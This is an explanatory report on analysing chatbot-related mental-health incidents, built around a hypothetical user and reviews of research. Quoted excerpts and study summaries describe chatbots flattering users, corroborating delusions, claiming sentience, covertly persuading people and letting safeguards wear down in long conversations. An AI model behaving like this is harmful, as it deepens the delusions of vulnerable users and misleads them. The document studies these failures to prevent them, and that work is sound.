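The dates also need care. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for when an incident started, ended and came to light but doesn't define these dates. The end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For Martin, the harm started by 11 March, when he first wrote about the mission, and ended around mid-May, when he stopped believing in it. The company learned of it on 20 April from his sister's complaint. Sidhu and colleagues recommend marking each entry in a first report as known, estimated or unknown, so the mid-May date would be marked as estimated.

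| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January | Martin uses the chatbot at work for less than an hour a week | Transcript |
| 2 March | He loses his job | Employer's letter |
| 3–10 March | He sleeps about four hours a night (estimated) | Clinical history |
| 5 March | He first chats past midnight, and soon does so every night | Transcript |
| 9 March | The company switches on chat memory for his account | Change log |
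| 11 March | He first writes that he has a mission | Transcript |
| 13 March | The chatbot first refers to the mission in a new conversation without prompting | Transcript |
| 18 March | He rings a clinic about his sleep and gets an appointment for 8 April | Clinic record |
| 20 March | He stops answering a friend's calls | Phone record |
| 24–26 March | His phone is broken; he sleeps better and sounds calmer | Sister |
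| 3 April | His sister visits, reads the chats and rings a doctor | Sister, doctor's notes |
| 4 April | He enters hospital | Hospital record |

The third column matters as much as the second, because an analyst who doesn't record each date's source will soon forget which dates came from a machine log and which from someone's memory.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A full transcript is the best evidence of what the user and the chatbot wrote, and when. Martin's sister would have dated the mission to late March, but the transcript places it on the 11th. Transcripts can also be very long. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes a case series that drew on 391,562 messages. An analyst with that many messages has to search or sample them, and should record how.

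A transcript doesn't show whether Martin had slept, or whether he believed what he typed. It may be missing conversations he deleted. It also usually leaves out some of what shaped the replies, such as the system prompt, the stored memories and the model version.

A chat log can be misleading on its own. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In the excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appeared to corroborate his delusions and contradict medical advice. A drug was also involved, and someone who had read only the chats might well have missed it.

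A clinical history supplies this kind of information. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* gives the example of a 30-year-old software developer with a first episode of psychosis. Her doctors recorded no earlier psychiatric illness or drug misuse, a good record at work, and several stresses that had built up before she fell ill. Her mother had suffered from depression, but there was no known psychosis in the family. Almost every item in such a history could go in the predisposing or precipitating column, and so could the absence of a usual factor, such as earlier psychiatric illness or drug misuse.

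Doctors write their notes to treat the patient and may barely ask about chatbots. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists a report on 38 psychiatric patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse, but nobody had systematically recorded how long or how intensively they used chatbots.

Version records and change logs show which model Martin used and what the company changed while he was using it. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep organisational records too, including documented safeguards and who approved each change. These matter because a log can show that memory was turned on for Martin on 9 March, but not why the company thought this was safe. The log also can't show how the change affected him.

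A company can also feed Martin's messages to an earlier version of the model and compare the replies. This works well for a single reply but badly for a month of conversation, because Martin would have written different messages if he had received different answers.

Having no alarms in a company's records is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what a model did, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

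Relatives can describe what the person was like before the problems began, which no log contains, and they often notice the first changes in sleep or mood. But they also know the outcome, which can affect how they remember and explain earlier events. A sister may remember a quiet dinner in February as the first sign of illness if she has read the chats, or blame the person's redundancy if she hasn't. It helps to ask relatives for dates and incidents before causes, and to check the dates against messages or bank records.

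Court filings can reveal documents that a company would otherwise keep private, such as internal emails and complete chat logs. But a complaint is one side's argument. The lawyers who wrote it chose the excerpts and had no reason to dwell on other causes. The company's answer has the opposite bias. An analyst should treat an allegation in a complaint as a candidate factor and look for the exhibit that supports it.

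Press reports can help identify incidents, but they are a poor source for explaining them. Journalists write about unusual and terrible events, so a collection of press stories can't show how common a harm is or which users are most at risk. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes a review of 36 cases from the media, in which a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes occurred among adolescents. This may be because adolescents are more vulnerable, or because editors are more likely to run a story about a teenager's death.

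The same publication also shows how easily weak evidence can pass for strong. It describes its material as 35 clinical cases, but some of the entries in its table are opinion articles, conceptual papers or reviews, and one is a survey of 1,004 students. Several documents can also rely on the same witness. If Martin's sister talks to a newspaper and then sues, and an incident database summarises the newspaper story, she is the only witness behind the article, the lawsuit and the database entry.

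The analyst should rate confidence that the factor was present separately from confidence that it contributed. Nobody doubts that memory came on for Martin on 9 March, but it is much less clear whether it harmed him. A single label such as "confirmed" would hide that difference.

### A test for each heading

With the evidence in hand, the analyst can ask one question for each of the four Ps.

- **Predisposing: was the factor there before the harm began?** Almost everything in Martin's life was, so a second question is needed. *Rethink formulation prompt questions*, a worksheet for people who work with families, includes a useful one: is there any evidence that this is influencing the current problem?
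- **Precipitating: did the harm begin soon after it?** The factor should be an event or a change, and one that makes this sort of harm more likely.
- **Perpetuating: would the harm have faded without it?** A factor can pass even if it had nothing to do with how the harm began.
- **Protective: did it limit the harm?** If a safeguard failed, the question becomes whether it would have limited the harm had it worked.

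There is no agreed cutoff for "soon". In the 36 media cases, the outcomes came anywhere from less than 48 hours to months after chatbot use began. An analyst should therefore choose a period before looking at the timeline, or she will be tempted to extend it to include the factor she already suspects. Two weeks would be reasonable for Martin. The loss of his job, the week of bad sleep and the start of chat memory all fall within it.

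The perpetuating test is counterfactual, and the best evidence for it is usually an interruption. Martin slept better and sounded calmer while his phone was broken from 24 to 26 March, which is the kind of change Owen suggests looking for. This suggests that something about the chatting kept the belief going. It doesn't show what, because the broken phone took away the replies, the stored memories, the notifications and the late nights all at once.

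### Martin's grid

The grid below has a row for each level and a column for each P. The first word in brackets shows whether the factor was present, and the second shows how likely it is to have contributed.

| Level | Predisposing | Precipitating | Perpetuating | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Father had a psychotic illness (known, medium) | A week of very short sleep (estimated, high) | Short sleep continued (estimated, high); avoided his friend (known, low) | Trusted his sister enough to show her the chats (known, high) |
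| AI system | Tendency to agree with users (known, medium) | None found: same model version since January | Replies added detail to the mission (known, high); memory carried it into new chats (known, medium) | Advice to see a doctor, but only in short chats (known, low) |
| Company | Did not test very long conversations before release (known, medium) | None found | Evening notifications invited him back (known, low) | Break reminder, which failed on phones (known, medium) |
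| Setting | Lived alone (known, low) | Lost his job (known, medium) | Three-week wait for an appointment (known, medium) | Sister rang a doctor (known, high) |

Two boxes are rightly empty, because Weerasekera tells clinicians to complete only those that offer a plausible explanation. Finding nothing can also help rule out a cause. The model didn't change between January and April, so a new version can't explain why Martin fell ill in March.

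An analyst who concentrates on the user and the chatbot would overlook factors like the wait for an appointment. *Suicide in People With Co‐occurring Substance Use and Mental Health Conditions* adds a heading to the five Ps for the patient's experience of services, including whether he could get access to them. In an AI incident, the user's experience of services belongs to the surrounding setting.

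A filled grid sorts the factors but doesn't show how one led to another, so the next step is to describe those links. The Betsy Lehman Center's *The 5 Rules of Causation* gives a sentence pattern for this, adapted from material by the US Department of Veterans Affairs: a cause leads to an effect, which makes the event more likely. In the center's example, noise in an emergency department distracts a doctor who is entering a medication order, which makes a wrong dose more likely.

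Martin's main links might read as follows:

- The loss of his job led to a week of short sleep, which made a delusion more likely in a man whose father had been psychotic.
- The model's tendency to agree led to replies that added detail to the mission, which made it more likely that he would go on believing in it.
- Late-night chatting led to more short sleep, which made both the belief and further chatting more likely.
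- The missing break reminder led to unbroken sessions of five or six hours, which made it more likely that he would chat through the night.

Writing the sentences exposes weak links. For Martin, "Living alone led to..." is hard to finish without guessing, so the contribution of living alone is rated low. The pattern also discourages vague blame. One of the five rules in *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention* is to describe specifically what occurred. An engineer can check "the break reminder did not appear in the phone app" but not "poor safeguards".

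### Factors that are hard to sort

PsychDB warns trainees that precipitating and perpetuating factors often overlap. *Interstitial cystitis*, a review of a painful bladder condition, includes a table that lists unemployment under both headings. The simplest solution is to divide the factor by time. Losing a job is an event that can set off a problem, and the months out of work that follow can keep it going. Weerasekera similarly counts a loss as precipitating if it is acute and perpetuating if it is ongoing.

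Sycophancy can also be both a predisposing and a perpetuating factor. The model's general tendency to agree is predisposing because it was there before Martin fell ill, and the evidence for it comes from tests of that version of the model. The replies that elaborated on his mission are perpetuating because they came afterwards, and the evidence for them is in the transcript. An analyst needs both kinds of evidence because the model may have responded to Martin differently from how it usually responds. If the company had released a more sycophantic version in early March, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the release would also be a candidate for the precipitating factor.

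Chat memory was not a precipitating factor, although it was switched on two days before Martin first mentioned the mission. No reply in the transcript used a stored detail until 13 March, two days after the belief had appeared. Memory may still have perpetuated the belief, because from 13 March onwards the mission could carry over into any new conversation Martin opened. For a user who had had memory on for a year before falling ill, it would be a predisposing factor.

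Some safeguards fail only in long conversations. On 12 March, twenty messages into a chat, the chatbot suggested that Martin talk to a doctor. On 29 March, about three hundred messages in, it answered a very similar message by describing the next stage of the mission. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* offers a possible reason. A model bases each reply on its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and when delusional material fills the window, a reply that fits the delusion becomes the most likely continuation. Training also shapes the reply, so the article overstates this when it derives the reply entirely from the window. Still, the account would explain why a safeguard that works in short tests could fail in a conversation as long as Martin's.

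The safeguard goes under "protective", with a note on when it failed. Listing it under "predisposing" as well would count it twice. The company's decision not to test long conversations goes under "predisposing" because it is a separate fact, with its own evidence and remedy.

An investigator could also list absent protective factors without end. Martin had no therapist, flatmate or dog, and no psychiatrist was reading his conversations with the chatbot. Any of these might have helped. Hospital investigators treat a failure to act as a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act, a rule set out in Relias Media's *Five rules to follow with root-cause analysis*. By this rule, a doctor's failure to prescribe a drug can't have caused a death unless the doctor should have prescribed it.

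The rule suits hospitals, which have written standards for nearly everything. Applied strictly to chatbots, it would excuse too much, because few settled duties exist and a company could keep its omissions from counting as causes by promising nothing. A looser version seems fairer, in which a missing safeguard counts if the law required it, the company had promised it, or similar companies commonly provide it. The missing break reminder in Martin's case counts because the company had announced one. The lack of a psychiatrist reading along doesn't count, though anyone may still propose one for the future.

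Losing a protective factor differs from never having had it, and *Suicide in People With Co‐occurring Substance Use and Mental Health Conditions* recommends that nurses attend to both. Martin's friend had rung him every week for years. When Martin stopped answering on 20 March, he lost something that might have checked his belief. That loss can go in the grid as a perpetuating factor, whereas a man who never had such a friend would have no comparable event to enter.

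### A model is not a patient

Clinicians formulate the problems of patients, and one may reasonably object that a chatbot isn't a patient, since it has no childhood and cannot fall ill. If an analyst writes "predisposing factors", it is unclear whose predispositions she means.

She uses "predisposing factor" to mean a condition that made the harm to Martin more likely, wherever it lay. A trained tendency to agree counts, and so does a company's habit of testing only short conversations, though Martin is the only person in the grid with a delusion.

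A more awkward version of the objection is that the trouble may have lain in the interaction between Martin and the chatbot rather than in either of them. Weerasekera's own grid offers a precedent, because it has a column for the couple. If one partner in a marriage pursues and the other withdraws, examining either of them alone won't reveal the pattern. One could add a fifth level, "the interaction", to Martin's grid.

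It seems better to record the interaction in the links, where the loop between late-night chats and lost sleep already appears, than in the grid. A preventive measure needs somebody to carry it out. A company can change the replies, and Martin's family can change what happens at two in the morning, but nobody is in charge of the interaction. The drawback is that the grid, read without the links, makes the factors look more independent than they were.

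The objection does point to two differences between a model and a patient. The first is that a patient's vulnerabilities are his own, whereas millions of people use the same model with the same tendencies. The model's sycophancy therefore can't explain why Martin fell ill and his colleagues, who used the same chatbot at work, did not. The analyst has to look for that explanation in the user and setting rows, or in the length of Martin's conversations.

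The other difference concerns the order of events, because a person who is already becoming ill may choose to use a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* lists long, solitary and night-time use among the likely risk factors that people can change, but some of that use may instead be an early symptom.

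Martin's timeline doesn't establish whether night-time chatting was a precipitating factor, which is a reason to leave it out of that column. He was already sleeping badly on 3 March, two days before his first late-night chat, and bad sleep can be a response to losing a job or the beginning of a psychosis. The chatbot can stay in the formulation, because heavy use that began as a symptom could still have kept the belief going.

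### Where to stop

An analyst using a scheme with sixteen boxes may be tempted to fill them all. With enough effort, the analyst could connect Martin's delusion to his school, the housing market and the price of computer chips. If everything is a factor, the formulation explains nothing and nobody knows what to do first.

*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes a legal maxim of Francis Bacon's, under which an injury is traced back through its causes only until those already found can bear the whole responsibility for it. This makes sense for deciding who should pay, but it stops too early for preventing the next harm. Under this rule, an inquiry into Grok's replies about South Africa might have ended with the employee who changed the prompt, without examining the review process he evaded.

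Accident investigators stop at a different point. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on investigating technological failures, uses counterfactual reasoning to separate causes from context, then separates the causes peculiar to one incident from the root causes that threaten future safety. Clinicians are even more selective. The experts Spencer polled, for example, preferred simple formulations. *Rethink formulation tips and tricks for facilitation*, a companion to the family worksheet, has the group pick three perpetuating factors and make someone responsible for each next step.

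A workable rule is to keep a factor in the formulation if there is evidence that it was present in this case, the harm would probably have been less likely or less bad without it, and knowing about it would change what somebody does to prevent the next case. The analyst stops tracing a factor's own causes when going further back would no longer change the remedy.

Suppose the break reminder failed on phones because an engineer forgot to include it in the phone app. An analysis that stopped there would lead to a reprimand, and it would break the five rules, which require a preceding cause for any human error. The analyst then finds that the company's release checklist had no test on phones, which changes the remedy from a reprimand to a new line on the checklist. The test was missing because the company was in a hurry, but knowing this doesn't change the remedy, so the analyst can stop there.

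Martin's job loss takes less time to analyse. He lost his job because his employer closed a branch, and studying the closure would not help to protect the next user. The analysis entirely excludes a television documentary about spies that he watched in February. Although it would make a good story, there is no evidence that it affected him.

The third condition favours factors with an obvious remedy, and a company applying it to itself may decide that factors that are expensive to fix wouldn't change what it does. So the analyst should keep a list of what she left out and why, and let somebody outside the company read it. If her reading of the condition would exclude family history, it is too narrow. Nobody can change Martin's father, but knowing about him changes how quickly a doctor should respond when Martin goes a week without sleep, so he belongs in the formulation.

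How much analysis to do also depends on the time available. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act allows ten days to report a serious incident involving a death. They propose that the first report list suspected causes and that later reports give the fuller analysis. For Martin, a first version might contain the timeline, the model version and three or four candidate causes, with most of the grid still empty.

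The last step is to turn the important factors into measures. Macneil and colleagues value formulation partly because it shows what to tackle and in what order. For Martin there might be five:

| Factor | Measure | Who does it | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies added detail to the mission | Test each new model on long conversations with a simulated deluded user, and delay release if it elaborates | Company's safety team | Share of test conversations in which the model elaborates |
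| Memory carried the mission into new chats | Keep beliefs of this kind out of stored memory | Company's memory team | Checks of stored memories in test accounts |
| Break reminder failed on phones | Add a phone test to the release checklist | Company's app team | Reminder appears in every tested version |
| Short sleep | Ask people who report a week of very short sleep about unusual beliefs, family history and night-time chatbot use | Clinic | Share of such patients whose notes contain the answers |
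| Three-week wait | See patients with worrying answers within two days | Clinic | Time from first call to appointment |

The company would probably start with the phone test, which takes an afternoon, but it should put most of its effort into the replies. Of the factors at the company's or the model's level, the replies are the one that most likely kept Martin ill, and other users are receiving similar replies. Evening notifications get no measure for now because their contribution is rated low. If other users' transcripts show that people often return to a delusion within minutes of a notification, the analyst should raise that rating and add a sixth row.

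## What keeps a harm going during long chatbot use

Of the five Ps, perpetuating factors add the most to a single-cause explanation, if they exist in chatbot use and can be measured. Sleep researchers faced the same two questions about insomnia.

### Insomnia that outlasts its cause

*A Behavioral Perspective on Insomnia Treatment* (Spielman, Caruso and Glovinsky, 1987) divides the causes of chronic insomnia into predisposing, precipitating and perpetuating factors. Suppose a woman who has always been a light sleeper starts sleeping badly when her father falls ill. She goes to bed at nine to catch up, naps in the afternoon and lies awake worrying about the next day. By the time her father recovers, she is spending ten hours in bed for six hours of sleep, and the habits she formed to sleep better are keeping her awake.

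Clinicians can test this account because it implies a treatment. Sleep restriction, which Spielman also helped to develop, limits a patient's time in bed to roughly the hours she actually sleeps, and lengthens it as her sleep improves. It does nothing about the father's illness or the lifelong light sleeping. Randomised trials have since found that it reduces insomnia, which is good evidence that the extra time in bed was part of the problem. (It isn't proof, since a treatment can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does with a headache.)

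A perpetuating factor in chatbot use should pass the same test: changing it should weaken the harm even after the trigger has gone.

### A loop in numbers

With chatbots, the obvious candidate for what keeps a harm going is a loop in which the user states a belief, the reply strengthens it, and the user's next message is more certain. As an illustration with made-up numbers, a belief might start at a strength of 10 and be multiplied in each exchange by a combined gain, which is the chatbot's gain times the user's gain. The chatbot's gain is the belief's strength in the reply divided by its strength in the user's message. The user's gain is its strength in the user's next message divided by its strength in the reply. After *n* exchanges, the strength is 10 × (user's gain × chatbot's gain)ⁿ.

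| Situation | User's gain | Chatbot's gain | Combined gain | Strength after 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive user, agreeable model | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 67 |
| Receptive user, less agreeable model | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sceptical user, agreeable model | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Receptive user, agreeable model, and a friend who cuts the belief by 40% after every fifth exchange | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.99 on average | 9 |

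The belief grows only when a receptive user talks to an agreeable model and nobody else intervenes. The sceptical user ends up with almost no belief after talking to the same model, which is one way a product could harm a few people without harming most of its users.

The friend has to keep calling for the effect to last. If she called only once, after the tenth exchange, the belief would regain its lost strength within five or six exchanges and still reach 40 by the twentieth. A less agreeable model lowers the gain at every exchange, so it has more effect than one good conversation with a friend.

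The trigger matters little here. At a gain of 0.9, a shock that doubles the starting strength to 20 fades to 2.4 after 20 exchanges, while at a gain of 1.1, a starting strength of 5 grows to 34. Someone reading any single reply would not easily notice the difference between those two gains.

Real beliefs don't grow without limit, and nobody's gain stays constant for 20 exchanges. The arithmetic is useful mainly as a guide to checking whether each side's messages strengthen the other's, and by how much.

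### Formal models of flattery and belief

Several researchers have developed more realistic versions of this loop. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), the gain is again the product of two factors, the chatbot's tendency to echo the user and the user's love of flattery. Once the gain passes a threshold, an undecided user drifts towards certainty and the belief sustains itself.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough model. The user is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who changes her mind by exactly as much as she thinks each piece of evidence justifies. She begins undecided about some question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each possible opinion with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot has two relevant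 facts to choose from. It replies either impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or sycophantically, by making whichever claim, true or false, best supports the opinion she has just voiced. She assumes the reply is impartial, updates her belief and speaks again.

In their settings, a fact that fits a belief is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the belief is true as if it is false. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds on the belief by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds will be more than 99% sure of a false belief once she has had twelve more replies supporting it than opposing it.

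Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users reached 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half the time when every reply was.

Their most informative comparison is with a chatbot that makes false claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but fewer at every level. Both chatbots could invent facts, so the difference comes from the feedback. This comparison is the closest a formal model gets to Spielman's test.

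Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies, which helped but didn't solve the problem. A chatbot that could state only true facts still produced false certainty, because it could pick the facts that suited the user. Users who knew that chatbots may flatter were much safer, though moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. Very frequent sycophancy misled fewer because they could spot it. When the researchers combined the remedies, informed users did somewhat worse with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts than with one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

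This shows that flattery can be enough to cause a spiral in a user who reasons well, but not that it caused one in any actual person. The simulated user never loses sleep and has no friends she could stop seeing. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises existing models in general for assuming that nothing outside the conversation influences the user. In Martin's case, they would leave out the influence of his sister and the friend who used to ring him.

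### Tests with simulated users

Other researchers have tested real chatbots on simulated people. The largest such study of loops is an audit by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They propose that chatbots fall into "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that would support most people reinforce the mechanism behind a user's illness. For example, reassurance helps most worried people but can keep obsessive-compulsive disorder going.

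A language model played the simulated users. There were 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or coming to depend on the chatbot. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another language model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

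Among simulated users with a disorder, chatbot replies scored as most worrying for those with psychosis or mania and least worrying for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received significantly less worrying replies. Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis.

The effect of vulnerability also depended on the chatbot. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots with obsessive-compulsive users, but far worse than the others with manic users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 1 with almost all users. An analyst who says that a user's mania made the replies dangerous therefore also has to say which chatbot the user was talking to.

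This interaction between user and chatbot was statistically clear, but other effects were larger. Based on the published test statistics, the choice of chatbot alone accounted for more than five times as much of the variation in scores as the interaction did, and the user's vulnerability alone for nearly three times as much. The scores therefore mostly reflected that some chatbots were worse overall and some users were at more risk overall. The audit also supports the closer fit between particular replies and particular illnesses that the hypothesis predicts, but less strongly than the name "vulnerability-amplifying" might suggest.

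Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles sleep restriction. They took the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and compared how the conversation continued with and without the replacement. The chatbot's next reply was less worrying after the replacement, and the difference showed no significant sign of fading over five further exchanges. The estimated effect over those exchanges was a modest 0.41 on a ten-point scale, but it means that one bad reply made later ones somewhat worse, as expected of a perpetuating factor.

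Ten exchanges is short compared with a month of nightly use. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models in conversations of up to 101 messages, about 50 of them from the chatbot. The conversations covered two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a separate program labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

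At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by depth 11 and 15% to 44% by depth 101. Much of the drop came early. For Google's Gemma 4 and the medical request, the share of safe answers fell from 85% to 38% over the first six replies and then to 15% over the next 45. A company that tested only the first reply would miss nearly all of this decline, but testing even a dozen messages would reveal much of it.

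The simulated users' messages became milder as the conversations went on, but the replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, still present in the conversation, made further ones more likely. But a mild message such as "and the next step?" can continue a harmful request, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The simulated users were also manipulators, whereas Martin believed what he wrote. The experiment shows that safeguards wear down under pressure over a long conversation, but not whether sincere delusion wears them down in the same way.

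*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers varied the user's age, sex and income to create 2,160 scenarios, then ran each with four models, producing 157,054 exchanges. A language model classified 37% of the replies it rated as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

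Those percentages can't reveal a loop, because the simulated user's messages followed preset clinical stages in which the user got worse however well the chatbot replied. The rating model also rated each reply without the preceding conversation, so it could easily miss a reply that was harmful only in context.

The audit's simulated users responded to what the chatbot wrote, but they were instructed to bring about a safety failure, and a conversation ended once the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. Some of the rise in risk over time may reflect the simulated users' persistence, and conversations with an early safety failure dropped out of the later averages. Clinicians found most of the sampled exchanges realistic, so style is not the main problem.

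Tests with simulated users can measure the chatbot's gain (how much it amplifies what the user says) fairly well, but the simulated user's gain depends on the role-playing model and its instructions. A simulated user can write "I'm certain now", but it has no belief that can become fixed. It also won't resign from a job or stay awake for four nights, and nobody can interrupt its chatbot use by visiting and taking away its phone. Simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how many real people would be drawn in, or how long they would stay ill.

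### What real chat logs add

To study the user's half of the loop, researchers need conversations with people who did become deluded. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the 391,562 messages mentioned earlier from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. They used a language model to label each message using 28 categories and checked a sample by hand.

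About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot attached grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations ran more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

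Romance may keep people talking, but people who already plan to talk for a long time may also be more inclined to romance. Moore and colleagues call these findings correlations. They also had no comparable logs from heavy users who stayed well, so we can't tell from their data whether 37.5% is an unusual amount of flattery.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs to study who was influencing whom. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model in which each endorsement makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with time. Influence can run along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each one's earlier messages to their own later ones.

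The model fit the logs much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't merely echoing a delusion that was running its own course. With so many messages, the test would detect even a faint influence, so the size of the influence matters more. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised by nearly half the odds that a user's next message would endorse a delusion.

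The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. On average, a delusional reply roughly tripled the odds of another, and the effect was still detectable 17 replies later. Users also had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning. The chatbot affected users less strongly than they affected it, but for longer.

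This finding should change how analysts fill in the perpetuating column. A chatbot that keeps to its own earlier statements could sustain a delusion even while the user is wavering, yet most discussion of these harms concerns sycophancy. The remedy would also differ, because training a model to flatter less would not necessarily teach it to retract what it said earlier.

Mehta and colleagues showed that one side's earlier messages help to predict the other side's later ones, but this does not establish cause. Something they did not measure, such as a run of sleepless nights or the topic of the conversation, could explain both. The labels were also rough, since the majority of human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time when the language model marked a user's message as delusional. All 19 people in the study had come to serious harm, so it does not show how often such loops start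 and then die out.

Researchers can, however, experiment on the chatbot's side by giving real conversations to other models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users and had newer models answer the users' messages. In the excerpts chosen for delusional content, 86% of the chatbots' original replies were delusional. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced such replies 16% of the time. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, produced them 50% of the time when it answered the same messages again. Because the excerpts were chosen for their bad replies, a second attempt was bound to look better. The original chats may also have included memory or a system prompt that the test lacked.

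Conversation length mattered in this study too. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt in which a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when the history was longer, even after the researchers controlled for how delusional the chatbot's earlier messages had been. A long history is therefore a perpetuating factor that a company can measure and change, for instance by giving the model less of the old conversation. As with a replay of Martin's chats, though, this test can't show how a user would have responded to a better answer.

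### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People may be harder to influence than all this implies, and a good experiment supports this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

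Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is strong evidence against the idea that weeks of chatbot use will shift people's beliefs merely by adding up. It is weaker evidence against the loop, because the covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, while a sycophantic one builds on it. The experiment therefore didn't test a cycle of mutual agreement. The participants also presumably didn't bring up economic policy in the early hours every night. An average can also hide rare harms. If one user in a thousand were vulnerable to a spiral, the experiment would have included about three of them.

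The 21-point result may be more relevant. People changed their minds when the conversation was about the subject, which suggests that an analyst should count messages about the belief before counting weeks or hours of use. In Martin's case, she might learn far more from three long nights of conversation about the mission than from a month of work emails drafted with the chatbot.

An experiment that encouraged delusions in half its participants would be unethical, but a company could come close to Spielman's test by comparing safeguards. When a conversation shows signs of a delusion, the company could choose at random between two responses that clinicians consider acceptable, such as suggesting a break or continuing without the earlier messages in the model's context. It could then compare how many users return to the belief after each response.

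## Published clinical cases of delusions during chatbot use

A few clinicians have published case reports that include both a medical history and excerpts from the patient's chats. The two most detailed describe adults with no history of psychosis who used GPT-4o through sleepless nights and were later hospitalised.

### A woman looking for her brother

In "You're Not Crazy", Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

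After being on call left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using GPT-4o for everyday tasks and to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" she could use to build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

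Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking very fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

The presenting problem is her conviction that she could talk to her dead brother. As in Martin's grid, the first confidence rating is for presence and the second is for contribution.

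| Factor | P and level | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety | Predisposing, user | Medical record | Known, low |
| Daily stimulant | Predisposing, user | Medical record | Known, medium |
| Brother's death | Predisposing, user | Clinical history | Known, medium |
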